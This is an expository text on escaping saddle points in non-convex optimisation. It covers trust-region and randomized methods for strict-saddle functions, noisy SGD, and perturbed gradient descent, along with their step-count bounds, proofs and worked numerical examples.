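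Goyens and Royer put a lower bound on the model's decrease in each region:

- Where the gradient norm is at least τ, the decrease is at least ½τ·min(Δ, τ/ℓ), because even the best step straight downhill achieves that much.
- Where the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −γ or lower, the decrease is at least ½γΔ², because a step of length Δ along the eigenvector achieves it.
- In the strongly convex bowl around a minimum, the decrease is at least ½α‖s‖².

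The true function differs from the model by at most ρ‖s‖³/6. This error is cubic in the step length, whereas the guaranteed decrease is at worst quadratic, so the decrease exceeds the error once Δ is small enough. Sun and colleagues fix such a Δ in advance, while Goyens and Royer adjust it as the method runs. Their method computes the ratio of the actual decrease to the predicted one, rejects the step and shrinks Δ if the ratio is too low, and may enlarge Δ if it is high. They prove that Δ never falls below a fixed level that depends on τ, γ, α and the smoothness constants.

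Each successful step in the gradient and curvature regions therefore lowers f by at least a fixed amount. Since f cannot fall by more than f(x₀) − f*, the number of such steps is finite, whatever the starting point. In the strongly convex region, a step that reaches the edge of the trust region also lowers f by a fixed amount. A step that stays inside the trust region is a Newton step.

Close to the minimum, Newton steps converge quadratically. The step s = −H⁻¹g cancels the gradient to first order, since g + Hs = 0, and only the error from the changing Hessian remains. That error is at most ρ‖s‖²/2, and ‖s‖ ≤ ‖g‖/α in the bowl, so the new gradient g′ satisfies

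‖g′‖ ≤ (ρ/(2α²))‖g‖².

Each step therefore replaces q = ρ‖g‖/(2α²) with a value of at most q². Starting from q = ½, five steps bring q below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### How the bounds depend on ε

For general non-convex functions, the standard bound for trust-region methods with these two tolerances grows like ε^(−5/2). Variants of the method bring this down to ε⁻², and the cubic-penalty method reaches ε^(−3/2), which is the best possible rate for a large class of methods that use second derivatives. Goyens and Royer prove a different kind of bound for strict-saddle functions. The number of steps is at most a constant times

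max(1/τ², 1/γ³, 1/α³, 1/(α²δ)) + log₂ log₂(2α²/(ρε)),

with α, γ, τ and δ replaced by 1 wherever they exceed 1. The constant in front depends on ℓ, ρ and f(x₀) − f*, among other things. This form simplifies their nine-term maximum, and on a curved surface a related constant takes the place of ρ.

The bound on the number of steps depends on the accuracy ε only through the double logarithm. In the worked example, once the gradient norm is below 0.024, four more steps are enough for ε = 10⁻⁶ and six for ε = 10⁻¹². Tightening ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ adds about one step to the bound for strict-saddle functions, but multiplies the ε^(−5/2) bound for general functions by ten billion.

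The curvature tolerance does not affect the bound, because a point with a small gradient and any curvature below the tolerance must be in the curvature region, where γ determines the decrease.

The difficulty now lies in the constants, which can be poor. For finding the eigenvector of a matrix's smallest eigenvalue, Goyens and Royer's bound grows like the inverse cube of the gap between the two smallest eigenvalues, so halving that gap can multiply the bound by eight.

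Minimising the model exactly can also take up to d products of the Hessian with a vector. To reduce this number, Goyens and Royer analyse a variant based on conjugate gradients, an iterative method for minimising a quadratic. It needs one such product per iteration. If the method finds a direction with curvature below α, the current point cannot be in a bowl. If the gradient norm is also below τ, a randomised search looks for a direction with curvature of −γ/2 or lower. The number of products per step then scales with √(ℓ/α) and √(ℓ/γ), up to logarithmic factors, when these are smaller than d. However, the user has to supply τ, γ and α.

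### Estimating the constants during the run

For many problems nobody knows these constants in advance. *A Line-Search Descent Algorithm for Strict Saddle Functions with Complexity Guarantees* (O'Neill and Wright, 2020) studies the search for a low-rank matrix, where all the constants depend on the unknown solution, mainly through its smallest non-zero singular value, s. There, γ is s/6 and the gradient threshold scales with s^(3/2). The minima are not isolated, so a weaker regularity condition replaces strong convexity.

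Their method starts with a guess ŝ that is at least as large as s, and repeats the following procedure:

1. If the gradient norm is at least a fixed multiple of ŝ^(3/2), take a gradient step. A line search starts with a long step and shortens it until the function falls enough.
2. Otherwise, run a randomised search for a direction of negative curvature. If it finds one with curvature of −ŝ/12 or lower, move along it, which lowers the function by at least a fixed multiple of ŝ³.
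3. If the search finds no eigenvalue below −ŝ/6, assume that a solution is near and run gradient descent. At each step, check whether the gradient is shrinking as fast as it would if ŝ were accurate. If it is not, halve ŝ and go back to the start.

A guess that is too large wastes little computation, because the check in the third step quickly detects it. Once ŝ lies between s/2 and s, the tests classify points correctly unless the randomised search fails. Gradient descent then starts only near a solution and runs to completion. So with high probability, ŝ never drops below s/2 and is halved at most log₂(2ŝ₀/s) times, where ŝ₀ is the first guess.

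The total number of steps grows like 1/s³, plus a term proportional to log(1/ε)/s for each round of gradient descent. The dependence on ε is logarithmic instead of doubly logarithmic because gradient descent shrinks the error by a constant factor per step, whereas Newton's method squares it. O'Neill and Wright also avoid a final eigenvalue search, which could require computation that grows like 1/√ε_H for a curvature tolerance ε_H. They bound the smallest eigenvalue from below using the gradient of the original matrix function, which takes little computation.

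The method still requires a starting guess above s and a Lipschitz constant for that gradient. Its other built-in constants come from a theorem about this family of matrix problems, so it does not carry over directly to other strict-saddle functions.

### A random start inside each step

In the worst case, any deterministic method needs at least on the order of d function values, gradients or Hessian-vector products to escape saddle points in d dimensions. Dragomir, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this known result in *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension*, and give a randomized method for which the number grows only logarithmically with d.

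Most software uses a version of the trust-region method that runs conjugate gradients on the model from a step of zero and stops at the edge of the trust region or when the remaining error is small. At an exact saddle the gradient is zero, so the computed step is also zero and the method gets stuck.

Dragomir and colleagues instead start conjugate gradients from a random vector of small length σ, typically 10⁻⁶. Near a saddle, each iteration multiplies the component along a direction of negative curvature by at least 1 + μ/(2ℓ), where μ is the smallest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at any stationary point. In a million dimensions, a random vector of length 10⁻⁶ has a component of about 10⁻⁹ in a given direction. If μ/ℓ = 0.1, that component grows to 1 within about 425 iterations, or about 380 in ten thousand dimensions. Near a minimum, conjugate gradients move from the random start back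 towards the lowest point of the model, so the perturbation disappears and the method converges quadratically.

Moving away from the saddle does not guarantee that the function decreases, since the path may follow a nearly flat direction. The new method therefore takes one more gradient step on the model when the conjugate gradient iterates reach half the trust-region radius. Near a saddle whose Hessian has no eigenvalue close to zero, the model's gradient grows with distance from the saddle, so either the original gradient or the gradient at half the radius is large enough to give a substantial decrease.

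The saddle-escape theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The gradient and the Hessian are Lipschitz, with constants ℓ and ρ.
- At every stationary point, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least μ in absolute value.
- The gradient norm is at least some fixed constant at every point farther than a radius R from all stationary points, with R at most μ²/(4ρℓ).
- The noise length σ is below a threshold that depends on these constants.

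Under these assumptions, if an iterate comes close enough to a saddle, then with probability at least 1 − p the function value falls by at least a fixed multiple of μ²Δ²/ℓ, where Δ is the radius at the moment of escape. The number of trust-region steps needed grows only like log log(d/(pσ)).

The assumptions imply the three strict-saddle conditions but are stronger. The assumption on μ excludes every problem whose minima form a continuous family, including the matrix problems of O'Neill and Wright. Dragomir and colleagues believe this assumption could be relaxed, but expect the extension to be difficult.

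The user does not have to supply τ, γ, α or the target accuracy. The threshold for σ is usually unknown, but choosing σ much too small adds only a logarithmic factor to the bound. However, the bound depends poorly on the ratio ℓ/μ and on the largest trust-region radius allowed.

### From the sample to new data

In data problems f is usually an average of losses over n sampled points, and the aim is a low average loss on data outside the sample. The strict-saddle conditions also help to bound this generalisation error. If the average loss on the sample meets the conditions of Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz and n exceeds both L/τ and ℓ/γ, their bound of 2L²/(αn) on the effect of dropping one data point also limits how far the minimiser's expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest achievable. As before, L and ℓ limit the slope and curvature of each loss.

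Let x̂ minimise the full average f, and let x̂ᵢ minimise the average without point i. Write fᵢ for the loss on point i and Δᵢ = fᵢ(x̂ᵢ) − fᵢ(x̂) for the increase in that loss when point i is left out of the fit. Since x̂ᵢ does not depend on point i, fᵢ(x̂ᵢ) is on average the loss on new data of a minimiser fitted to n − 1 points. The average of fᵢ(x̂) over i is f(x̂), which in expectation is no higher than the lowest achievable loss on new data. The expected average of the Δᵢ therefore bounds the excess loss, so it remains to bound each Δᵢ.

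The first two steps rule out a large gradient and clear negative curvature at x̂ᵢ, because the other losses together have zero gradient and no negative curvature there, and the missing loss adds too little to reach either threshold. So x̂ᵢ lies in a region around some minimum of f where f is strongly convex.

The third step is the standard argument for strongly convex functions. Let x̂ be the minimum in that bowl. Strong convexity gives (α/2)‖x̂ᵢ − x̂‖² ≤ f(x̂ᵢ) − f(x̂). The right-hand side is at most Δᵢ/n, because x̂ᵢ does at least as well as x̂ on the other points taken together. The slope bound gives Δᵢ ≤ L‖x̂ᵢ − x̂‖. Squaring this and substituting the other two inequalities gives Δᵢ² ≤ 2L²Δᵢ/(αn), and dividing by Δᵢ gives the result.

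The proof does not fully justify taking x̂ to be the centre of the bowl. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz note that all minima have the same average loss, but Δᵢ involves the loss on a single point. Suppose two minima a and b tie, with half the points having loss 0 at a and 1 at b, and the other half the reverse. Leaving out any point makes the minimum where that point's loss is 1 the better of the two on the remaining points. The average rise is then ½, however large n is. The argument is sound when tied minima give the same loss on every point, as symmetry ensures in principal component analysis, where w and −w are equivalent. Without such a symmetry, exact ties on a random sample are unlikely, so the assumption that all minima of the sample average are global is strong.

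With the constants of the worked example, ℓ = 5.75 and L = 1, the theorem's bound holds from n = 12 onwards and is 0.0043 at n = 1,000. It shrinks like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n that standard arguments give, and does not depend on the dimension d. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz also treat the case in which only the average loss over all possible data is known to be strict saddle. The number of data points needed then grows in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors.

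The bound can also be used to decide how accurately to solve the sample problem. An ε-second-order stationary point, with ε below both τ and γ²/ρ, is within ε/α of a minimiser. Stopping there adds at most Lε/α to the loss on new data, which is no more than the statistical error bound when ε ≤ 2L/n.

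## How noise carries SGD away from a saddle

Trust-region methods use second derivatives to find a descent direction at a saddle. SGD uses only gradients, and the gradient is zero at an exact saddle. Ge and colleagues proved in 2015 that random noise makes up for the missing curvature information. The noise moves the iterate slightly along the direction of negative curvature, and ordinary gradient steps then enlarge that displacement until the function value falls.

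### The algorithm and its guarantee

Their method changes SGD in one respect. At each step it draws a random vector nₜ of length 1, with every direction equally likely, and adds it to the stochastic gradient gₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(gₜ + nₜ).

By symmetry, nₜ has mean zero and the same variance in every direction. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so that variance is 1/d. In a million dimensions, the component in any one direction is typically about 0.001. The noise in gₜ might vanish in the one direction that leads down, and adding nₜ ensures that there is some noise in that direction. If the gradient noise already has some variance in every direction, the proof works without nₜ. *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2018) assumes only that there is noise along the escape direction.

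The theorem has four assumptions:

- The function f is (α, γ, τ, δ)-strict saddle.
- Its values stay between −B and B.
- It is ℓ-smooth and has a ρ-Lipschitz Hessian.
- The stochastic gradient never differs from the true gradient by more than a fixed distance Q.

The function cos x meets all the conditions on f, with B = ℓ = ρ = 1, α = γ = τ = ½ and δ = π/6. The worked example x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4 is unbounded, so it doesn't meet them all, but the argument near its saddle still applies.

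Under these assumptions there is a largest allowed step size η_max. For any failure probability p and any step size η up to η_max/max(1, log(1/p)), the method starts from any point and runs for about η⁻² log(1/p) steps. With probability at least 1 − p, its last iterate is then within about √(η log(1/(ηp))) of some local minimum. Both estimates omit large factors that depend on d and the other constants.

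The step size η therefore controls both accuracy and running time. For SGD to end within a distance κ of a minimum, η must be roughly κ², so the number of steps is roughly κ⁻⁴, and halving the distance multiplies the steps by about 16.

### Growth along the downhill direction

Suppose f has a strict saddle at the origin, and let y be the coordinate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −γ. To second order, f changes by −γy²/2 in this direction, so its slope is −γy. One step of the method gives

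yₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηγ)yₜ − ηξₜ,

where ξₜ is the component of the total noise, gₜ − ∇f(xₜ) + nₜ, in this direction.

Without noise, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηγ. For (y² − 1)²/4, whose second derivative at 0 is −1, this factor is 1.1 when η = 0.1. Starting from 10⁻⁶, the displacement reaches 0.4 once 1.1ᵗ exceeds 400,000. This takes 136 steps on the quadratic model, since ln 400,000 / ln 1.1 ≈ 135.3. It takes one more step on the full function, where the update is 1.1y − 0.1y³.

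The iterate barely moves for most of that time. After 72 steps its displacement is still below 0.001, and the function has fallen by less than a millionth. Starting ten times closer to the saddle would add only 24 steps, but an iterate that started exactly on the saddle would never move.

Noise removes that exception. Applying the update t times gives

yₜ = (1 + ηγ)ᵗy₀ − η Σ (1 + ηγ)ᵗ⁻¹⁻ˢ ξₛ,

with the sum running over s from 0 to t − 1. Early noise matters most, because more steps have multiplied it. If the noise terms are independent with mean zero and variance σ², their variances add up as a geometric series, and the variance of yₜ is

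η²σ² · ((1 + ηγ)²ᵗ − 1) / (2ηγ + η²γ²).

Here σ² is the variance in a single direction, so the noise vector has mean squared length dσ². When the stochastic gradient is exact and only nₜ is random, σ² = 1/d.

After many steps the variance is close to (ησ²/(2γ))(1 + ηγ)²ᵗ, the same as for a noise-free run from a random starting displacement of typical size σ√(η/(2γ)). Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, describes the same mechanism, in which each step multiplies the squared displacement by (1 + ηγ)² and the noise adds a further amount.

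With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the equivalent starting displacement is 0.22σ, so noise with σ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ helps about as much as starting 10⁻⁶ from the saddle did. Ge and colleagues add far stronger noise, with σ² = ½ on the two-variable function x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4. If SGD starts exactly on the saddle, the standard deviation of y in the quadratic model passes 0.4 after 11 steps.

### Why the function falls on average

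Moving away from the saddle is not enough, because the noise also pushes the iterate uphill in the other d − 1 directions. Each push is small, but in high dimensions there are many.

Along a direction with positive curvature λ, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ, so the effect of old noise fades and the variance levels off at ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). The average rise in f from this direction is λ/2 times the variance, which is at most ησ²/2 as long as ηλ ≤ 1. Together, the other d − 1 directions therefore raise f by at most (d − 1)ησ²/2 on average.

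Along the downhill direction the variance keeps growing, and f falls on average by γ/2 times the variance. Ge and colleagues let the process run for T steps, where T is the first time at which

Σ (1 + ηγ)²ᵏ ≥ d/(ηγ),

with k running from 0 to T − 1. At that time the average fall along the downhill direction is at least dησ²/2. This exceeds the largest possible rise elsewhere by ησ²/2, so on the quadratic model f falls by at least ησ²/2 on average. If the gradient at the starting point is not quite zero, it can only add to this.

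The closed form of the sum gives T ≈ ln(2d + 1)/(2ηγ), so the waiting time grows only logarithmically with d. For ηγ = 0.01, T is 82 in two dimensions and 730 in a million dimensions. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the bound gains a term proportional to log(σ_max/σ_min)/(ηγ), where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest standard deviations of the noise across directions.

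The fall in f depends much more heavily on the dimension d. With σ² = 1/d, it is only η/(2d). Jain and Kar give a fall of η/4 in their textbook version of the lemma, but they treat the added noise as having variance 1 in every direction instead of 1/d.

### Two runs with the same noise

The calculation so far holds for a quadratic function. To extend it to f, Ge and colleagues use a coupling, which here means comparing two runs that start at the same point x₀ and receive the same noise. One run uses the gradients of f, and the other uses those of the quadratic model of f at x₀. The comparison below omits logarithms and constants.

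SGD runs on the quadratic model for about 1/η steps, and each step adds a random push of size η. The pushes partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number, which gives a distance of about η · √(1/η) = √η. The growth factor (1 + ηγ)ᵀ increases this distance, but only by a factor of about √(2d), whatever the value of η.

At a distance of √η from x₀, the Hessian of f differs from the Hessian at x₀ by at most ρ√η. A push of size η therefore changes the gradient by slightly different amounts in the two runs, with a difference of about η · √η = η^(3/2) per step.

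Each noise vector is independent of everything before it, so each of these discrepancies has mean zero given the past. The sum of 1/η of them is therefore about η^(3/2) · √(1/η) = η. If they all pointed the same way, they would add up to √η, which is as large as the gradients being compared, and the comparison would be useless. Other errors, such as the change in the Hessian within a single step, do not cancel, but each is only of size η², so they also add up to about η.

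The two gradients therefore stay within about η of each other. Each step moves the iterate by η times the gradient, so after 1/η steps the two positions also differ by about η. By then, both runs have moved about √η from x₀.

The quadratic model falls by ησ²/2 in expectation. Replacing one position with the other changes the model by about √η · η = η^(3/2), and the model's third-order error is about ρ(√η)³, which is also of order η^(3/2). For small enough η, the expected fall is larger than both errors, so f also falls in expectation by an amount of order η.

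These estimates can fail when the noise is unusually one-sided, but this happens with probability at most of order η². Even then f cannot rise by more than 2B, so these cases add at most a term of order η² to the average. This is one of two places where the proof relies on f being bounded.

*Noise is All You Need* (2024), a paper on noisy SGD for private data, handles the changing Hessian differently. If the smallest eigenvalue at the starting point is at most −√(ρε), at least half of that negative curvature remains within a distance of ½√(ε/ρ). The proof shows that if the iterate travels that far within a set number of steps, f falls by an amount of order ε^(3/2).

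### Where the gradient is large

Away from stationary points, a single step is enough to lower f on average. Smoothness gives, for η ≤ 1/ℓ,

E[f(xₜ₊₁)] ≤ f(xₜ) − (η/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + (ℓ/2)η²dσ².

The middle term is the decrease from moving downhill. The last term is the increase from the noise, which raises the value of an upward-curving function on average. If the gradient norm is at least √(2ηℓdσ²), the decrease is at least twice the increase, and f falls on average by at least ½ℓdσ²η². When only the added vector nₜ is random, dσ² = 1, so f falls on average by at least ½ℓη².

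This threshold shrinks with the step size, so for small η it lies below the τ in the definition of a strict-saddle function. The proof uses the lower threshold because the saddle argument needs a small gradient. With a gradient of size τ, the iterate would travel a fixed distance in 1/η steps, however small η is, so the quadratic model could become inaccurate.

### Why the iterate stays near a minimum

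In the bowl around a local minimum x*, the pull of strong convexity and the push of the noise combine, for η ≤ α/ℓ², into

E‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖² ≤ (1 − ηα)‖xₜ − x*‖² + η²dσ².

The pull of the gradient and the push of the noise balance when the mean squared distance is ηdσ²/α. The iterate therefore stays at a distance of about √(ηdσ²/α), because the noise never weakens.

For the function x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4, reducing the step size η from 0.1 to 0.001 brings the iterate closer to the minimum at (0, 1) but slows its escape from the saddle. The typical distance from the minimum falls from about 0.20 to about 0.019, according to the quadratic model around the minimum. The number of steps needed to leave the saddle rises from 11 to 3,234, by the same measure as before.

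Even when the average distance is bounded, an unlucky run of noise can push the iterate out of the bowl. Ge and colleagues show that this is unlikely using Azuma's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of random terms strays far from zero when each term has mean zero given the past and a bounded size. This step requires the bound Q on the gradient noise. For an iterate that starts within about √η of x*, the probability of first crossing the radius √(η log(1/(ηp))) at any given step is at most of order η³p. Over about η⁻² log(1/p) steps, these probabilities add up to roughly ηp log(1/p), which is below p/2 for small η. The guarantee covers only these steps, so the iterate could still leave later.

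### Counting the steps

Here, a point is called settled if its gradient norm is below √(2ηℓdσ²) and every eigenvalue of its Hessian is above −γ. When η is small enough that √(2ηℓdσ²) is below both τ and αδ, every settled point is within √(2ηℓdσ²)/α of a local minimum, a distance of order √η. The reasoning is the same as for ε-second-order stationary points.

At a point that is not settled, either the gradient is large or it is small and the curvature is clearly negative. If the gradient is large, one step lowers f by order η² on average. If the gradient is small and the curvature is clearly negative, about 1/η steps lower f by order η. In both cases, f falls by at least cη² per step on average, for some constant c > 0.

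Since f stays between −B and B, its total expected decrease is at most 2B, so the method takes at most 2B/(cη²) steps on average to reach a settled point. By Markov's inequality, it reaches one within 4B/(cη²) steps with probability at least ½.

This holds from every starting point, so if the first attempt fails, the same reasoning applies from wherever the iterate is. Eight rounds bring the probability of failure below 0.004. About log₂(2/p) rounds bring it below p/2, which accounts for the factor log(1/p) in the theorem. Once the iterate settles near the minimum, it stays there for the rest of the run with probability at least 1 − p/2.

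The final point of the run is therefore a valid answer, and the program does not have to detect when the iterate arrived. The argument concerns averages over the noise, so f may rise many times in any one run.

### Steps on a curved surface

For problems with equality constraints, Ge and colleagues project the new point back to the constraint surface after every step. For a step of length η, the projected point is at most 4η²/R from where a step that stays in the tangent space would end, where R is a lower limit on the surface's radius of curvature. On the unit circle, R = 1. A tangent step of length 0.1 from (1, 0) ends at (1, 0.1), and the projection moves that point by about 0.005, which is within the bound of 0.04.

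Over 1/η steps, these corrections add up to order η, which is small compared with the distance of √η that the noise produces. So the rest of the proof is the same, with the tangent gradient χ and the matrix M in place of the gradient and Hessian, and the number of steps is again of order η⁻². Ge and colleagues use this version for tensor decomposition.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's notation hides every factor that is polynomial in d, Q, B, ℓ, ρ, 1/α, 1/γ, 1/τ and 1/δ. The limit η_max depends on the same quantities, so a user who does not know them cannot tell whether a step size is small enough.

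The dependence on d is the most serious of these. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of gradient evaluations at d⁴ or more. For a thousand variables, d⁴ is a trillion.

A rough calculation suggests where such a power of d could come from. The expected fall near a saddle is η/(2d) when only the added vector is random, and the error of the quadratic model is Cη^(3/2) for some constant C. The fall exceeds the error only if η is below 1/(4C²d²). Even if C did not depend on d, 1/η² would then grow like d⁴. Jain and Kar give a milder estimate, with η at most 1/d and a total running time of order d³, but they leave out constants and assume the stronger noise. All these figures are upper bounds on what the method needs. Jin and colleagues later proved that, with exact gradients, a number of steps that depends on d only through logarithmic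 factors is enough.

Jin and colleagues also relax two of the assumptions. They need only a finite gap between f(x₀) and the lowest value of f, instead of a bound on f everywhere, and they allow gradient noise of any size if large values are rare enough.

With a fixed step size, the method stops improving at a distance of order √η from the minimum. Ge and colleagues suggest using the theorem to get into a bowl and then decreasing the step size in proportion to 1/t. The function is strongly convex there, so by the standard analysis of SGD the distance to the minimum shrinks like 1/√t. In practice it is hard to know when to switch, because noisy gradients give no clear signal that the method has entered a bowl.

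The theorem also guarantees only a local minimum, because the three conditions allow local minima that are not global. For small η, the argument that the iterate stays near a global minimum also applies to these.

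## How many steps escape takes

In 2017 Jin and colleagues showed that, with exact gradients, the d⁴ in the bound of Ge and colleagues can be replaced with a power of log d. Their method, perturbed gradient descent, adds a small random jump to ordinary gradient descent when the gradient becomes small.

### The algorithm line by line

The user supplies ℓ, ρ, the accuracy ε, an allowed failure probability p and an upper bound on f(x₀) − f*. From these the method computes a logarithmic factor

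K = 3 log(dℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/(cε²p)),

with the upper bound in place of f(x₀) − f*, and it uses K = 12 if the formula gives less. The number c is a small constant that does not depend on the problem. The method also sets a waiting time T = Kℓ/(c²√(ρε)). Each iteration then has three lines:

1. If the gradient norm is at most √c·ε/K² and the last jump was more than T steps ago, store the current point as x̃ and jump to a random point within distance r = √c·ε/(K²ℓ) of it.
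2. If the last jump was exactly T steps ago and f is not at least c√(ε³/ρ)/K³ lower than at x̃, stop and return x̃.
3. Take a gradient step with step size c/ℓ.

The jump is so short that it changes the gradient by at most ℓr, which equals the gradient threshold in the first line. Its only purpose is to move the iterate some distance along the downhill direction. If the curvature in that direction is −√(ρε), each gradient step multiplies this distance by 1 + c√(ρε)/ℓ, so the waiting time T is long enough for more than K doublings.

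The method returns x̃ rather than its latest point because the test applies to x̃. The gradient at x̃ was small, and if the Hessian there had an eigenvalue of −√(ρε) or lower, f would almost certainly have fallen after the jump.

For ε ≤ ℓ²/ρ, the method returns an ε-second-order stationary point with probability at least 1 − p. The number of steps is at most a constant times

(ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²) · log⁴(dℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/(ε²p)).

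For larger ε plain gradient descent is enough, because no eigenvalue is below −ℓ and every point passes the curvature test.

The first factor is the classical bound for gradient descent to reach a small gradient. The fourth power of the logarithm comes from the thresholds. While the gradient is above the threshold, each step lowers f by at least c²ε²/(2ℓK⁴). After a successful jump, f falls by c√(ε³/ρ)/K³ over T steps, which is c³ε²/(ℓK⁴) per step. Both rates are of order ε²/(ℓK⁴). Since f can fall by at most f(x₀) − f* in total, this limits the number of steps.

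Suppose ℓ = f(x₀) − f* = 1, ε = 10⁻⁴ and p = 0.01. Raising d from one to a million multiplies the log⁴ factor by about 6.5 and d⁴ by 10²⁴. But the log⁴ factor is still about 1.8 million in a million dimensions, so the theorem describes how the number of steps grows and is a poor estimate of actual running time.

### The band where a run stays stuck

A jump fails if it lands at a point from which gradient descent lingers near the saddle. The proof shows that such points fill only a tiny part of the ball around x̃. In 2019 Jin and colleagues published a shorter version of the argument for a variant with step size η = 1/ℓ. It uses a similar logarithmic factor K and three quantities:

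- a waiting time T = Kℓ/√(ρε)
- a required fall F = √(ε³/ρ)/(50K³)
- a distance S = √(ε/ρ)/(4K)

Call a starting point stuck if T steps of gradient descent from it lower f by less than F.

A stuck run cannot travel far. A gradient step of length s lowers f by at least s²/(2η), so the squared step lengths add up to at most 2η times the total decrease in f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance travelled in T steps is at most √(2ηT × total decrease). For a stuck run this is below 0.2√(ε/ρ)/K, so the run stays within S of x̃ even after adding the length of the jump. Within that distance, the Hessian differs from its value at x̃ by at most ρS = √(ρε)/(4K), a small fraction of the size of the negative eigenvalue.

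Suppose two runs of gradient descent start at points that differ only along the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue −κ, where κ ≥ √(ρε). If the Hessian were constant, each step would multiply the gap between the runs by 1 + κ/ℓ. The changing Hessian adds an error, but as long as both runs stay within S of x̃, that error is at most half the main term for all T steps. Since (1 + x)^(1/x) ≥ 2 for 0 < x ≤ 1, the main term grows by a factor of at least 2ᴷ. The final gap is therefore at least 2ᴷ/2 times the initial one.

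Two runs that both stay within S of x̃ are never more than 2S apart. If the initial gap exceeds 4S/2ᴷ, at least one must have left, and that run has lowered f by at least F. So on any line parallel to the eigenvector, all the stuck points lie within a segment of length 4S/2ᴷ.

In two dimensions the stuck points form a narrow band through the ball, and in higher dimensions something like a thin pancake. When the Hessian varies, the pancake can bend, and its exact shape is hard to describe, but the proof needs only a bound on its thickness. In their first paper, Jin and colleagues remark that approximating the bent pancake by a flat disc would lose polynomial factors in d.

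A random point in a d-dimensional ball of radius R typically has a component of only about R/√d in any one direction. The chance of landing in the band is therefore about √d times its thickness divided by R, and the proof bounds it by

256K²√d·ℓ/(√(ρε)·2ᴷ).

The numerator contains √d, and K is an exponent in the denominator. Quadrupling d doubles the numerator, but raising K by about one makes up for it, so escape takes only slightly longer in high dimensions. The jump may raise f, but by less than F/2, so f still falls by at least F/2 overall.

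On the function x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4 the two coordinates do not interact, so the starting points from which a run stays near the saddle at the origin form a straight strip along y = 0. With step size η = 0.1, only runs that start with |y| below about 2 × 10⁻⁹ are still within 0.4 of the line y = 0 after 200 steps. If the jump lands uniformly within 0.001 of the saddle, the chance of hitting that strip is about three in a million. Waiting another 24 steps reduces this chance by a factor of ten.

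The 2019 paper also removes the tests. Its simplest rule adds Gaussian noise with a typical length of about ε to every gradient and uses a step size of about 1/ℓ, whereas Ge and colleagues used noise of length 1 and a tiny step size. The rule has no stopping test, but after twice the number of steps in the bound, half of the iterates are ε-second-order stationary points, so a randomly chosen iterate has a fair chance of being one. Non-Gaussian noise also works if it has light tails and a minimum variance in every direction.

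### What the strict-saddle conditions add

So far the function has only needed a Lipschitz gradient and Hessian. If it also meets the strict-saddle conditions of Jin and colleagues, the user runs the method with

ε₀ = min(τ, γ²/ρ).

The algorithm then returns a point within δ of a local minimum after about ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε₀² steps, up to the logarithmic factor. The landscape determines this number, regardless of how accurate the final answer has to be.

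If f is also α-strongly convex and β-smooth within δ of its minima, plain gradient descent with step size 1/β can finish the job. Each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by a constant factor, so reaching a distance ε takes a further number of steps proportional to

(β/α) log(δ/ε).

The 1/ε² in the general theorem is thus replaced by a fixed term, 1/ε₀², plus a term logarithmic in 1/ε. For the function x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4, ε₀ is 0.028 and α is 0.47. Starting from the saddle, with ℓ = 5.75, the fixed term comes to about 1,900 steps before constants and logarithms. In the bowl, where β is about 3, improving the accuracy from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² adds about 90 steps, whereas 1/ε² would grow by a factor of a trillion.

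For minima that form a continuous family, Jin and colleagues replace strong convexity with a weaker condition. Write x* for the minimum nearest to x, and require

∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ (α/2)‖x − x*‖² + ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2β).

This says that the negative gradient points towards the set of minima strongly enough. After a step of size 1/β, the squared distance to x* is

‖x − x*‖² − (2/β)∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) + ‖∇f(x)‖²/β².

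Inserting the condition cancels the two gradient terms and leaves at most (1 − α/β)‖x − x*‖², so convergence is as fast as under strong convexity.

### Faster methods with exact derivatives

Gradient descent does not use the Lipschitz Hessian to move faster, but some other methods do. One is Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which keeps some momentum from earlier steps. In *Escaping Saddle Points Efficiently with Occupation-Time-Adapted Perturbations*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2020) restate a theorem by Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan for a version with random jumps. This version reaches an ε-second-order stationary point within about √ℓ·ρ^(1/4)·(f(x₀) − f*)/ε^(7/4) steps, times log⁶ of a quantity that includes d. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the factor 1/ε^(7/4) is 10⁷, compared with 10⁸ for gradient descent's 1/ε².

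Guo and colleagues change the direction of the jump. Their method tracks which side of its current value each coordinate has mostly been on, and is more likely to push it towards the other side. On x³, gradient descent starting from the right slows as it approaches 0, and a push to the left helps. They prove bounds no worse than those for uniform jumps, and networks trained faster with their method in experiments. This motivating example has a non-strict saddle, however, so the theorem does not cover it.

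Other methods with the rate ε^(−7/4) multiply the Hessian by a vector without forming the Hessian. For neural networks, such a product takes about as much computation as a gradient. These algorithms have nested loops, and in 2019 Jin and colleagues wrote that practical implementations did not yet use them. The cubic-penalty method needs fewer steps, about ε^(−3/2), but each step uses the full Hessian.

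For a long time nobody knew whether methods that use only gradients could improve on ε^(−7/4). *Continuized Nesterov Momentum Achieves the O(ε^(−7/4)) Complexity in Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) reports that the lower bound for finding a small gradient, on functions with Lipschitz gradient and Hessian, has recently risen from ε^(−12/7) to ε^(−7/4), which matches the best methods. Every ε-second-order stationary point also has a small gradient, so finding one cannot be easier for the algorithms that the lower bound covers. Jin and colleagues cautioned that the older bound covered only deterministic algorithms, whereas most saddle-escaping methods use randomness.

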